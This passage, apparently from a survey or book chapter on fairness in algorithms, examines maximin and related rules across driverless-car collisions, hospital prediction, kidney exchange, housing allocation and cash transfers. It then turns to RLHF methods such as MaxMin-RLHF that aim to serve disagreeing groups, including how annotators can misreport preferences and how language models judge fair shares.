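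Shared errors create a similar difficulty. Suppose ten employers each use software that wrongly rejects 20% of suitable applicants. If the errors are independent, all ten will reject about one suitable applicant in ten million. If the employers all use the same software and it makes the same errors everywhere, all ten will reject one in five. Each employer's error rate is the same in both cases, but in the second many more people lose the capability to find work.

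It can also be unclear who has violated a floor. Suppose Maya has 12 free hours a week and needs 5 of them to keep up her friendships. Three agencies each introduce forms that take her 3 hours a week. After the first two she still has 6 hours, but the third leaves her with 3. Under London and Heidari's condition, which forbids taking away someone's last acceptable combination of capabilities, only the third agency would be at fault. Dividing the 7 hours she can spare among all three agencies would be fairer.

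Floors therefore face the objection too, but they have one advantage over local maximin. An agency applying a floor has to learn about the wider circumstances of the people it affects, which it can partly do by asking them, but it doesn't have to compare those circumstances with everyone else's, as it would to find out who is worst off overall.

### Records that follow people between systems

Data on the same people's dealings with lenders, employers, insurers and public agencies would show how serious the aggregation problem is in practice. Researchers could check how often the group that does worst in one system also does worst overall, then calculate everyone's total under three rules: maximising the sum in each system, applying maximin in each system, and applying leximin to the running totals. If local maximin usually came close to leximin on the totals, Franke's objection would matter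 less to designers. If local maximin often left every group worse off, as in the city example, designers should stop using it without coordination.

These calculations would be reliable only if a decision in one system didn't affect what happened in another. Someone refused a loan might be unable to buy a car, and then lose a job because of it. To measure such effects, a lender could approve a random selection of applicants just below its usual cutoff. Researchers could then compare their employment, housing and debts over several years with those of similar applicants the lender refused.

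For floors, researchers could instead ask a sample of people to see a doctor, find work or claim a benefit, and record every service they had to use. Each service would separately judge whether it met its own floor. If many people failed at these tasks even though every service had passed, regulators would have to set floors for the whole process and divide responsibility for meeting them.

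## What happened in high-stakes decisions

Researchers have studied what rules that favour the worst off would do in car crashes, hospitals, kidney exchanges and housing services. Most of the evidence comes from applying a rule to invented cases or past records and estimating who would have gained and who would have lost.

### A collision algorithm for driverless cars

In 2017 the philosopher Derek Leben proposed that a driverless car should use maximin when it can't avoid putting somebody in danger. Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) explains his method:

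1. Estimate every person's chance of survival under each action the car could take.
2. Find the lowest chance under each action.
3. Choose the action whose lowest chance is highest.
4. If actions tie, remove the tied value and compare the next-lowest chances. If nothing separates them, choose at random.

Suppose a car with one passenger comes upon four pedestrians who have stumbled into the road. It can brake, which won't stop it in time, or swerve into a wall.

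| Action | Passenger's chance | Each pedestrian's chance | Lowest chance | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 99% | 5% | 5% | 3.81 |
| Swerve | 1% | 99% | 1% | 1.03 |

Under maximin, the car brakes. The passenger would have only a 1% chance of surviving a swerve, while each pedestrian has a 5% chance if the car brakes. Braking raises the passenger's chance by 98 percentage points and lowers each pedestrian's by 94, and the car would still brake if there were 40 pedestrians. If the 1% and the 5% were swapped, the car would swerve, although the expected deaths would hardly change. The decision therefore depends on a difference of four points, which is probably smaller than the error in any estimate a car could make in time.

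The fourth step can also go wrong. Suppose one action leaves four people with survival chances of 5%, 90%, 90% and 90%, and another leaves them with 5%, 5%, 5% and 99%. If a program removes every 5%, it then compares 90% with 99% and picks the second action, which leaves three people likely to die instead of one. Leximin avoids this by removing only one 5% from each list before comparing again.

Leben considers three objections. One is that survival isn't all that matters, since a young person has more years to lose. He replies that a designer could include expected years of healthy life. Another is that the rule rewards fragility. If better airbags raised the passenger's chance of surviving the wall collision from 1% to 10%, the car would swerve into the wall, and the passenger's actual chance of survival would fall from 99% to 10%. Philosophical Disquisitions answers that such dilemmas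 are rare and that airbags help in every other crash.

The last objection is that more people die under maximin. Leben replies that people behind a thick enough veil of ignorance might still choose it, and that every rule has counterintuitive results if a machine follows it consistently. But two of Rawls's three conditions for using maximin are not met here. The algorithm needs probabilities to run, and people guaranteed only a 5% chance of survival still have much to gain.

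*Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Keeling, 2017) also rejects Leben's answer. *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) describes a case that challenges any rule based only on harm. A motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd. The car can brake and let the motorcyclist hit the crowd, or accelerate into the motorcyclist and save the crowd. Keeling thinks it is permissible for the car to brake, because killing someone differs from letting people die.

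Keeling uses the example against the view that avoiding harm is all that matters, but it also counts against Leben. If the lowest chance of survival were 2% after braking and 5% after accelerating, Leben's algorithm would run the motorcyclist down. A designer could add penalties for killing, breaking the law or failing a passenger, but those penalties would then decide many cases that maximin was supposed to settle.

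Some philosophers doubt that these dilemmas will occur. Keeling reports Johannes Himmelreich's argument that a car going slowly enough to control whom it hits can usually avoid the collision, while a car going too fast to avoid it probably can't control whom it hits. Keeling replies that idealised cases still help identify what matters morally, much as the ideal gas law helps describe real gases.

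Ordinary driving is a harder test for maximin than rare dilemmas are. As a car approaches a crossing, a pedestrian who might step out is usually in more danger than the passenger. The slower the car goes, the safer the pedestrian is, so a rule that only maximized the lowest chance of survival would slow the car to a crawl.

### Predictions for different groups of patients

Hospitals use predictive models to decide who needs closer attention. In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested whether minimax training improves such models for the patients they serve worst. They used the records of about 264,000 patients from three American databases. Their models predicted death in hospital, stays of a week or more, and readmission within 30 days.

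They divided patients by age, by sex, and by race and ethnicity, and compared ordinary training with four kinds of alternative:

- a separate model for each group;
- training samples with equal numbers from each group;
- choosing among finished models by their result for the worst-served group;
- five versions of group DRO, the minimax method for neural networks.

These methods rarely beat ordinary training, either overall or for any group. Equal sampling did improve calibration for Black patients, meaning that predicted risks of death came closer to actual ones. The average gap fell from 0.0065 to 0.0030. When the groups were age bands, group DRO made predictions of death worse, particularly for younger patients, though calibration improved slightly for the oldest.

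One reason is that deaths are harder to predict in some groups than in others. In the largest database, 4.1% of patients aged 75 to 90 died in hospital, compared with 0.7% of those under 30. A model that gave everyone their age group's average risk would have a log loss, the measure the researchers used, of about 0.17 for the oldest patients and 0.04 for the youngest. Minimax training would therefore concentrate on the oldest group. One version of group DRO subtracts this baseline from each group's loss, and it did the least damage across age groups.

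The worst-served group also depends on the measure. AUC, the ranking measure that Lahoti and colleagues used, was lowest for the youngest and oldest groups, at 0.73 each, and highest for patients aged 30 to 44, at 0.89. The figure for the youngest group is very uncertain because the test data included only about 40 deaths in that group.

These results don't rule out gains where a group is tiny, as in the 2025 heart-scan study by Lee and colleagues. Most groups in the largest hospital database had more than 20,000 patients. Pfohl and colleagues recommend collecting more data on badly served groups, or measuring something new that makes their outcomes easier to predict.

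Better predictions don't help patients unless they lead to better care. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) compares improving a model with expanding the service it guides:

$$\text{prediction-access ratio} = \frac{\text{marginal value of expanding access}}{\text{marginal value of better prediction}}$$

Suppose a hospital has enough nurses to visit 50 patients a week, and 30 of those patients are in serious need. Ten more visits would reach another 5 such patients, while a better model would reach another 2 with the same 50 visits. The extra visits would reach 2.5 times as many additional patients as the better model, so the hospital should pay for them unless they cost more than 2.5 times as much. Minimax training can't add visits, because the number of nurses isn't one of the model's parameters.

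### Priority in kidney exchange

In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. Two or three pairs can swap in a cycle. A donor who comes without a patient can start a chain, in which each patient's own donor gives a kidney to the next patient. Exchanges usually look for the combination that produces the most transplants. This works against highly sensitised patients, whose blood tests rule out most donors and whose median wait is about three times as long as other patients'.

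McElfresh and Dickerson (2017), in *Balancing Lexicographic Fairness and a Utilitarian Objective with Application to Kidney Exchange*, calculated the loss from putting these patients first. In a theoretical model of large pools with many possible matches, strict priority reduces the total by at most 2/33, or about 6%. There is no loss once there is more than one unattached donor for every eight pairs.

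Real pools have fewer possible matches, so the loss can be far greater. Suppose an unattached donor could start a chain of 20 transplants for easy-to-match patients, or give a kidney to one highly sensitised patient whose own donor matches nobody. Strict priority requires the second option, which results in 95% fewer transplants.

McElfresh and Dickerson then tested milder rules on 314 real pools from the United Network for Organ Sharing, which runs a large American exchange. They varied the chance that each planned transplant would go ahead, because a late test often rules one out. If one transplant in a cycle can't go ahead, the whole cycle fails. At a 90% chance, a two-way swap yields 1.62 expected transplants and a three-way swap 2.19. At 50%, the figures are 0.50 and 0.38. Reaching a highly sensitised patient often takes a longer cycle, so it can increase the expected number of transplants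 when each is likely to go ahead, but reduce it when many fail.

The rules protect different people. One guarantees highly sensitised patients a share of the maximum number of transplants they could receive, and another gives their transplants extra weight. A hybrid, adapted from Hooker and Williams's threshold formula, prioritises highly sensitised patients only while the two groups' totals are close, and otherwise maximises the overall total.

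Suppose a pool can produce either 12 transplants for easy-to-match patients and none for highly sensitised patients, or 4 and 2 respectively. Guaranteeing highly sensitised patients even a tenth of the most transplants they could receive requires the second plan, which halves the total. The extra-weight rule chooses the second plan only if a transplant for a highly sensitised patient counts more than four times as much as one for an easy-to-match patient. The hybrid rule, with a threshold of a tenth of the largest total, keeps the first plan.

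The pattern was the same in the real pools. At its lowest setting above zero, the hybrid never lost more than 20% of the expected transplants, but in the worst cases highly sensitised patients got none. The guarantee always gave them at least a tenth of their maximum, but the worst-case loss of expected transplants rose steadily as transplants became less reliable. Giving these patients extra weight limited neither the overall loss nor theirs. The transplants lost overall would have gone to easier-to-match patients.

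Another weakness of the hybrid is that it compares the groups' transplant totals instead of their chances. If half of 80 easy-to-match patients and half of 20 highly sensitised patients get kidneys, everyone has had the same chance, but the formula treats the totals of 40 and 10 as a large inequality. A version based on each group's transplant rate would be easier to defend.

### Who gets housing support

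When an agency has fewer places than applicants, it has to predict something about each applicant and then decide who gets a place. Kuppler and colleagues (2022), in *From fair predictions to just decisions*, use "fairness" for the first step and "justice" for the second. In their proposal, a prediction is fair if its errors don't depend systematically on who the person is, and an allocation rule is just if it follows a well-defended principle, such as equality, desert, need or efficiency. A bank that lends to the applicants most likely to repay may have a just rule and still treat women unfairly if its model underestimates how often women repay.

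Suppose an agency has one place and two households, and its predictions are perfect.

| Household | Chance of homelessness without help | Chance with help | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| B | 50% | 20% | 30 points |

Ranking by need and maximin both give the place to A, while maximising total benefit gives it to B. Improving the model can't settle which rule to use. The rule also determines what the model should predict, since ranking by need uses only the first column of figures and ranking by benefit uses the last. An agency that starts by building a risk score has already partly committed itself to ranking by need.

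That order of work appears to be common. *A Human-Centered Review of Algorithms in Homelessness Research* (2024) found that 75.9% of the algorithms it covered prioritise people by their predicted vulnerability or influence. It criticises researchers for not asking which risks should count, and for which services.

Kube, Das and Fowler (2023), in *Fair and Efficient Allocation of Scarce Resources Based on Predicted Outcomes*, applied the benefit-based approach to the records of 10,043 American households that had used homeless services. Providers had offered places first come, first served. The researchers predicted each household's chance of needing homeless services again within two years under each of four services, from emergency shelter to help avoiding eviction. They then reassigned each week's households to that week's places to minimise the expected number that would return.

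In one version they added a constraint. If $p_{ij}$ is household $i$'s predicted chance of returning after service $j$, and $x_{ij}$ and $y_{ij}$ are 1 for the service it gets under the new and the original allocation and 0 for the others, then

$$\sum_j p_{ij}\,x_{ij} \;\le\; \sum_j p_{ij}\,y_{ij} + \delta \quad \text{for every household } i$$

With $\delta$ at 0.05, no household's predicted chance of returning could rise by more than 5 percentage points.

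| Allocation | Predicted returns | Households better off | Unchanged | Worse off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,855 | – | – | – |
| Fewest returns | 2,611 | 35% | 44% | 21% |
| Fewest returns with the constraint | 2,644 | 26% | 57% | 17% |

The version that protected every household from a large loss avoided only 33 fewer returns than the unconstrained version, which avoided 244. This constraint differs from a capability floor because it measures losses against what households happened to get before, so a household that had been badly served could remain so.

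The unconstrained version mostly helped people in greater need, although its objective did not favour them. Households that gained had an average monthly income of $872, compared with $2,009 for those that lost, and were more often already homeless. But those that lost had more children, an average of 1.4 compared with 0.5. So whether the worst off gained depends partly on whether they are identified by income or by the number of children at risk.

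These gains may be overestimated. Caseworkers had chosen the original services for reasons the records may not show, which makes the effect of each service hard to estimate. The same predictions were also used both to choose the new allocation and to score it. Where the model overrated a service for a household, the program was likely to assign that service, and the error then inflated the estimated gain.

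In *Community- and Data-Driven Homelessness Prevention and Service Delivery*, the same team, Kube, Das and Fowler, worked with community partners in St. Louis and compared optimisation with simple priority rules. Among households that were already homeless, those with at least two of three problems (alcohol, drugs and disability) came first for transitional housing, which lasts up to two years and includes social services. Other families with children came first for short-term rentals, and everyone else entered a lottery.

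The priority rules lowered the predicted rate of return by 1 percentage point and saved money. Minimising returns regardless of cost lowered the rate by 2.2 points, or 113 households, but raised spending by 25%. When the researchers made the optimisation keep costs down, it did about as well as the rules, so giving priority to households with several problems did little harm to the others.

However, the team had chosen these groups partly because the model predicted that they would benefit. The team had also expected to give priority to people with mental health problems, but they did relatively worse in transitional housing, so the team removed mental illness from the definition. The resulting rule gives priority to the worst off where it helps them, which is a weaker principle than maximin.

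### Strict priority when places run short

Strict priority can also widen the differences between social groups. In *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, Moon and Guha (2026) compare strict priority with a rule that reserves a fixed share of places for each category of need. Suppose there are 100 people in high need and 100 in lower need. Group X includes 80 of the people in high need and 20 of those in lower need, and everyone else is in group Y. The table shows the percentage of each group that gets a place, first under strict priority and then with 60% of places reserved for high need and 40% for lower need.

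| Places | Strict priority (X, Y) | Reserved shares (X, Y) |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 90, 60 | 84, 66 |
| 100 | 80, 20 | 56, 44 |
| 50 | 40, 10 | 28, 22 |

Under strict priority, members of X are 1.5 times as likely as members of Y to get one of 150 places, and four times as likely to get one of 50. The gap is 30 percentage points in both cases, so an agency that reported only the gap would miss the change in the ratio. Moon and Guha prove that the ratio can grow without limit as places become scarcer. With reserved shares, the ratio stays at about 1.3 in this example.

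Reserved shares also have a drawback. With 100 places, 40 people in high need go without housing while 40 in lower need are housed. If the categories measure need accurately, X's advantage under strict priority reflects its greater need and may be justified. If the scores are biased, the bias matters more when places are scarce.

### Need and benefit in randomised trials

Randomised trials give better evidence about who benefits, because chance decides who gets help. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) uses five such trials, covering grants to very poor families in India, job training, small school classes, acupuncture for headaches and a liquorice solution for sore throats after surgery. For each trial, it compares helping the people whose expected outcomes were worst with helping those who would gain most.

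People who were worse off tended to gain more in most of the trials, though the gains varied widely. When Sharma and Wilder gave their model part of the outcomes in advance, so that it could estimate benefits well, targeting by benefit did much better. That remained true when they gave extra weight to people at higher risk, and usually when they biased the data. Without the advance information, most of the trials had too little data to predict who would benefit. An agency that cannot predict this has a practical reason to help the worst off first, whether or not it accepts Rawls's argument for doing so.

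*Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about a charity's cash transfers in rural Kenya. In the 2022 working paper, which covers 4,749 households, the half predicted to be poorest without help consumed 45% less per person than the half predicted to gain most, but the transfers raised consumption by 64% more in the half predicted to gain most. Households headed by young or old people were more likely to be among the poorest, while those headed by middle-aged people were more likely to gain a lot. The published paper finds that choosing recipients only by poverty is unattractive unless the planner's preferences are "extremely redistributive", and maximin is the limit of such preferences.

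*Targeting In-Kind Transfers Through Market Design* (Waldinger, 2019) found the same trade-off in public housing in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The best waiting-list system depended on how much weight the city gave to reaching its poorest applicants.

### What the studies counted

These studies measure survival, prediction errors, transplants, returns to homeless services and consumption, but not capabilities. Haushofer and colleagues, citing Sen, acknowledge that their results might differ if they measured capabilities. Kube and colleagues describe a system in use in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that gives priority for housing to people it predicts will go to jail or need emergency health care. Agencies record these events, but they are little evidence of what else a person is able to do.

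Measuring capabilities instead of returns to homeless services could change which allocation looks best. A household that never contacts those services again may have found a secure home, or may be sleeping on a relative's floor because the last shelter was unsafe. Both count as successes in the records. Researchers could interview a sample of households two years later and ask whether they could stay where they were, cook, keep a job and leave a violent partner. If the allocation with the fewest returns also left fewer people without these capabilities, returns would be a reasonable substitute measure.

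### Where priority for the worst off did well

Priority worked best where the decision-maker could do something about the disadvantage. Highly sensitised patients gain from priority with little downside when the pool contains donors who match them, and households with several problems returned about 6 percentage points less often after transitional housing than after short-term rentals. Priority worked badly for older hospital patients, whose deaths remained hard to predict however the researchers trained the model. Before adopting maximin, a designer can estimate the most that the worst-off group could gain from any available option. If that gain is close to zero, the effort should go into finding new options.

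High stakes give limited guidance on when to use maximin, because they can be equally high for the people who lose under it. In Leben's example, the passenger could die, but so could the four pedestrians. Maximin is easier to defend when the worst off have much to gain and the others have little to lose. Using real preferences from housing cooperatives, *Rawlsian Assignments* (Demeulemeester and Pereyra, 2025) found that a Rawlsian rule for dividing apartments among families gave much more egalitarian results than the cooperatives' existing rule. A family that loses out under the Rawlsian rule gets an apartment it likes less, which is a modest loss compared with missing a transplant.

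The cases also differ in whether the same people are worst off each time. Someone equally likely to be any of the five people in Leben's collision would have a 24% chance of surviving if the car braked and 79% if it swerved. In a kidney exchange, however, the same highly sensitised patients are worst off in every run. If priority raised such a patient's chance of a match from 1% to 5% per run, the chance within 24 runs would rise from 21% to 71%. An easy-to-match patient who missed one run would probably find a kidney soon afterwards. McElfresh and Dickerson tested only single runs, so they may have overstated how much priority harms other patients over time.

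## Language models trained for people who disagree

A hospital or a housing agency can usually tell which outcomes are bad, but companies that train language models often have to learn what a good answer is from the choices of people who disagree.

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. A reward model learns to give each answer a score, called its reward, that predicts these choices. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the predicted chance that someone prefers $y$ to $y'$ is

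$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The language model then trains to produce answers with high rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as.

A single reward pools everyone's choices. Suppose 80% of the people comparing answers pick A over B nine times out of ten, and the other 20% pick B nine times out of ten. The pooled data favour A in 74% of comparisons, so A gets the higher reward. After training with a penalty weight of 0.1, a model that started out giving both answers equally often would give A about 35,000 times as often as B.

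When there are more than two possible answers, a single reward doesn't always favor the one most people prefer. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, under ideal conditions, the reward ranks answers as the Borda voting rule does, by how often each one beats a randomly chosen rival. Suppose 60% of people rank A above B above C, and 40% rank B above C above A. B beats a random rival 70% of the time and A only 60%, so B gets the highest reward although most people prefer A. But if the candidates also include three paraphrases of A, A beats a random rival 54% of the time and B only 52%, so A ranks above B. Many developers reduce each comparison to a majority vote before training, and A then wins with or without the paraphrases.

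A single reward cannot always represent the preferences of people who disagree. If three equal groups rank three answers ABC, BCA and CAB, two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Dong and Yu (2026) note in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that no single score can reproduce a cycle like this.

### A reward for each group

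Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proposed learning several rewards and applying maximin to them:

1. Choose the number of groups and start with one reward model for each.
2. Assign each person to the reward model that best predicts their choices.
3. Retrain each reward model on the choices of the people assigned to it. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments settle.
4. Calculate the average reward that each group's model gives to the language model's current answers, and find the lowest.
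5. Update the language model to raise that group's reward. Repeat steps 4 and 5.

If $r_u$ is the reward for group $u$, the language model $\pi$ solves

$$\max_\pi \; \min_u \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r_u(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where the last term is the penalty for drifting from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The method finds groups by what people choose, so a group may consist of people who like short answers and have no other disadvantage.

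Chakraborty and colleagues also prove what they call an impossibility result. It compares how well a group does under a model trained on pooled choices with how well it would do under a model trained for that group alone. The gap is at least

$$c\,\varepsilon_u\,(1-\eta_u)$$

where $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the data, $\varepsilon_u$ measures how distinctive its preferences are, and $c$ collects technical constants. Reducing a group's share from a half to a tenth makes this minimum 1.8 times as large. The result shows that pooling has a cost, but a model trained by maximin also falls short of a tailor-made one for some groups whenever their ideal models differ.

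The first MaxMin-RLHF experiment used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write film reviews. The majority group, which accounted for 80% of the data, preferred positive reviews, and the minority group preferred short ones. Training with a single reward produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were positive and short. These preferences are compatible, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when one group can gain only if the other loses.

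In a larger experiment, GPT-4 stood in for the human annotators. When the two groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices correctly 70.4% of the time. When the first group was ten times as large, the figure fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing. The researchers then trained a seven-billion-parameter model and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of the original model. The table gives the trained model's win rate, judged by the preferences of whichever group it served worse.

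| Pair of groups | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 57.5 | 52.0 | 45.1 |
| Second | 54.5 | 53.7 | 46.0 |
| Third | 55.6 | 52.6 | 45.0 |

MaxMin-RLHF learned from equal groups, so the middle column is the fairer comparison. Its advantage there is 0.8 to 5.5 points, on a test of only 50 prompts. Most of the improvement over the last column could therefore have come from balancing the data.

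### Known groups and other remedies

When the training data record people's groups, a developer can skip the first three steps. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, also skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. They give more weight to groups with larger losses, much as Diana and colleagues' minimax algorithm does. They tested the method on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 questions per country. Compared with ordinary training, it lowered the highest loss among the countries and raised the lowest accuracy.

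The prompts included the group's identity, so the model could answer differently for each country. The loss measures how well the model predicts a group's choices, so a group whose members disagree with one another will have a high loss however well the model serves them. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their method offers little advantage when groups are equally large and equally hard to learn.

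More recent results suggest that training only for the lowest-scoring group is a poor way to raise the minimum score. In *APPA*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) compared it with averaging the groups' rewards and with an adaptive method that gives more weight to groups with low past scores but ignores none. Under the adaptive method, a group whose past score is 0.1 below another's gets 2.7 times the weight. They trained three small models to match survey answers from different countries and from different groups of Americans.

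On the international survey, the adaptive method gave all three models a higher worst-group score than training for the lowest group alone. But on one task with the American data, training for the lowest group gave one model a slightly higher worst-group score (0.294 against 0.285), though a lower average. These results don't count against maximin as an aim, since the adaptive method often did better by maximin's standard. The test relied on another model's predictions of what each group would answer.

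A different approach puts a fairness constraint inside the reward model. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, measure how much probability the reward model gives, on average, to the answers people in each group actually preferred. They then limit the difference between groups:

$$\min_r \; L(r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |q_1(r) - q_i(r)| \le \gamma_i \;\text{ for every other group } i$$

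Here $L$ is the usual prediction loss and $q_i$ is group $i$'s average. Comparing each group only with group 1 reduces the number of constraints for 20 groups from 190 to 19. Any two groups can differ by at most the sum of their limits.

They tested the method on questions that don't contain enough information to answer, such as which of two people committed an offence. One model's score for relying on stereotypes fell from 14.7 to 6.8, while its accuracy on these questions fell by only 0.7 points. But the comparison was with the original language model, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra training rather than the constraint. The constraint also limits gaps between groups without requiring the lowest group to improve, so it allows levelling down.

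Developers can also give different groups different answers. Suppose half of a model's users value only answer A and half value only B. Any fixed mix of the two gives people half of what they want on average, while giving each group its own answer satisfies everyone. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) extend this idea to overlapping groups in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. Using people's ratings of four coffees, they divided the satisfaction each group would get from its best fixed mix by the satisfaction it actually got, so a lower ratio is better. For the worst-served group, the ratio averaged 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with a leading method that gives everyone the same mix.

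Giving each user a different answer works for preferences about things like coffee or tone of voice, but it doesn't help when the answer affects someone else, such as when a user wants help writing an insult about a minority.

### Why the lowest reward depends on the scale

Adding the same number to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, because the number cancels when the model subtracts one reward from another. In the method of Ramesh and colleagues, the implied reward is

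$$r(x,y) = b(x) + \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best model for that reward. The term $b(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels too. Comparisons therefore can't show that one group's reward is lower than another's, which is exactly what maximin needs to know.

Suppose group 1's choices imply that A is worth 2 more than B, and group 2's imply that B is worth 1 more than A. If we ignore the penalty for drift, the maximin share of A answers depends entirely on where each group's scale starts.

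| Where the scales start | Group 1's rewards (A, B) | Group 2's rewards (A, B) | Share of A answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group's worse answer is 0 | 2, 0 | 0, 1 | 1/3 |
| Each group's average is 0 | 1, −1 | −0.5, 0.5 | 1/2 |
| Each group's better answer is 0 | 0, −2 | −1, 0 | 2/3 |
| First row, with 3 added for group 2 | 2, 0 | 3, 4 | All |
| First row, with 3 subtracted for group 2 | 2, 0 | −3, −2 | None |

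All five rows fit the same choices. The first three are reasonable conventions, but they reflect different ideas of who is worst off. Starting from the average, for instance, means measuring a group's gain over an even mix of answers, so a group that was already badly served gets no extra help.

Maximising the sum of rewards selects A in every row, because the choice depends only on the difference between each group's rewards for A and B. But these differences aren't a reliable measure of how much each group cares either. A difference of 2 means group 1 picks A 88% of the time, and a difference of 1 means group 2 picks B 73% of the time. Group 1 may care more, or it may just find the two answers easier to tell apart.

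Choices can even reveal less when people make them more reliably. If someone always picks the answer they like better, nobody can tell whether they like it a little better or much better. Brodkey and colleagues use a number $\beta$ for how reliably choices follow satisfaction, which they measure from 0 to 1. In the worst case, the best fixed mix can be better than anything a method can learn from comparisons by a factor approaching

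$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{\beta}+1}{e^{\beta}-1}$$

That is 1.08 when $\beta$ is 1, but about 5 when $\beta$ is 10.

Developers can ask for ratings instead, as the coffee study did, though one person's 7 out of 10 may be another's 5. *APPA* scores every group in the same units, but its scores measure how closely a model matches a group's answers, not how much the group benefits. Anyone who applies maximin to learned rewards should at least state where each scale starts and check whether another reasonable starting point would change the result.

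### Gaining influence by reporting dissatisfaction

Under maximin, a group can gain by seeming worse off than it is. Suppose group 1 rates answer A at 9 and answer B at 4, while group 2 rates A at 3 and B at 7. A model that follows maximin gives A a third of the time, and each group's average satisfaction is about 5.7. If group 2 lowers both its ratings by 3 points, it appears worst off whenever the model gives any A answers, so the model always gives B. Group 2's real satisfaction then rises to 7, and group 1's falls to 4.

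When developers collect only comparisons, people can do something similar by changing how consistently they choose. If each group's better answer is scored 0, group 2 gains by picking B almost every time, because this makes A look like a large loss. If each group's worse answer is scored 0, group 2 gains by choosing almost at random, because it seems to get little from either answer.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that people can manipulate MaxMin-RLHF by misreporting their preferences. It proves the same for a method that maximises total welfare, and *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) finds that ordinary RLHF with a single reward can also be manipulated. In the example, lowering both ratings wouldn't change the result if ratings were summed, but group 2 could still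 switch it from A to B by rating A at 0 and B at 7.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a method that completely removes the incentive to misreport may achieve as little as $1/k$ of the best possible average welfare, where $k$ is the number of people giving feedback. The proof draws on a classic voting theorem, under which such a method must either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options.

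One proposed compromise estimates each person's preferences separately and takes the median for each feature of the answers. Exaggeration moves a median much less than an average. Under further assumptions about the data and the available models, the incentive to misreport shrinks as each person supplies more comparisons. But a median also limits the influence of a small group with sincere and unusual preferences, the kind of group that maximin is supposed to protect.

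### Choosing a principle without knowing one's position

Researchers can ask people which rule an AI system should follow, instead of inferring one from their preferences about answers. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, did this in five studies with 2,508 participants, whose payment depended on the result. Each participant belonged to a group of four in a tree-harvesting game. Some players had dense fields and others had sparse ones, and an AI assistant could help them.

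Participants chose between two principles for the assistant. The first was to maximise the group's total harvest, which meant working mainly in the dense fields. The second was to help the worst-off players. Some participants already knew which field they would have, while others had to choose before finding out.

Participants who didn't know their position chose to help the worst off more often than those who did, consistently across the studies. They also mentioned fairness more often when explaining their choice. In a later round, after learning their position, they were more likely to keep their original principle even when switching would have benefited them. Neither their attitudes to risk nor their politics adequately explained the choices.

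The finding about risk matters for the argument between Rawls and Harsanyi. A self-interested person with an equal chance of each position would expect a larger harvest under the maximising principle, so they would have to dislike risk strongly to reject it. The participants' concern with fairness fits better with Otsuka's idea that an arrangement should be justifiable to each person.

The studies are weak evidence for maximin, though. Participants had only two principles to choose from, so a prioritarian, a supporter of leximin and someone who wanted a guaranteed minimum could all have chosen to help the worst off. To tell them apart, researchers would have to vary how much helping the worst off reduces the total harvest. If helping a sparse field produced one extra log and helping a dense field produced 50, maximin would still favour the sparse field, but many participants might not. The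 game also made it obvious who was worst off because everyone's harvest was in the same units, whereas learned rewards don't provide a common unit for comparing people.

### How language models judge a fair share

Language models increasingly help people to negotiate and divide things, so the models' judgements about distribution matter. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave models questions that 150 people had answered in an earlier study. Each question described four people, usually pirates, who had divided ten items. The respondent took the part of one of them and either judged whether their share was acceptable or decided whether to swap it for another.

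The shares met different standards of fairness. A division is envy-free if nobody prefers another person's share, and proportional if each of four people gets at least a quarter of the total value as they see it. A weaker standard is that each person gets at least their maximin share, which is the most they could guarantee themselves by dividing the items into one part per person and taking the worst part. If two people divide three items that one of them values at 9, 6 and 5, a proportional share for that person is worth at least 10, but their maximin share is 9.

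Seven models agreed with the matching human answer between 55% and 67% of the time. Perfect agreement wasn't possible because people often disagreed with one another. Larger models and models with stronger reasoning didn't agree with people more often. The most recent model, GPT-5.6-Terra, reached 61%, while Phi-4, a much smaller model, scored highest at 67%.

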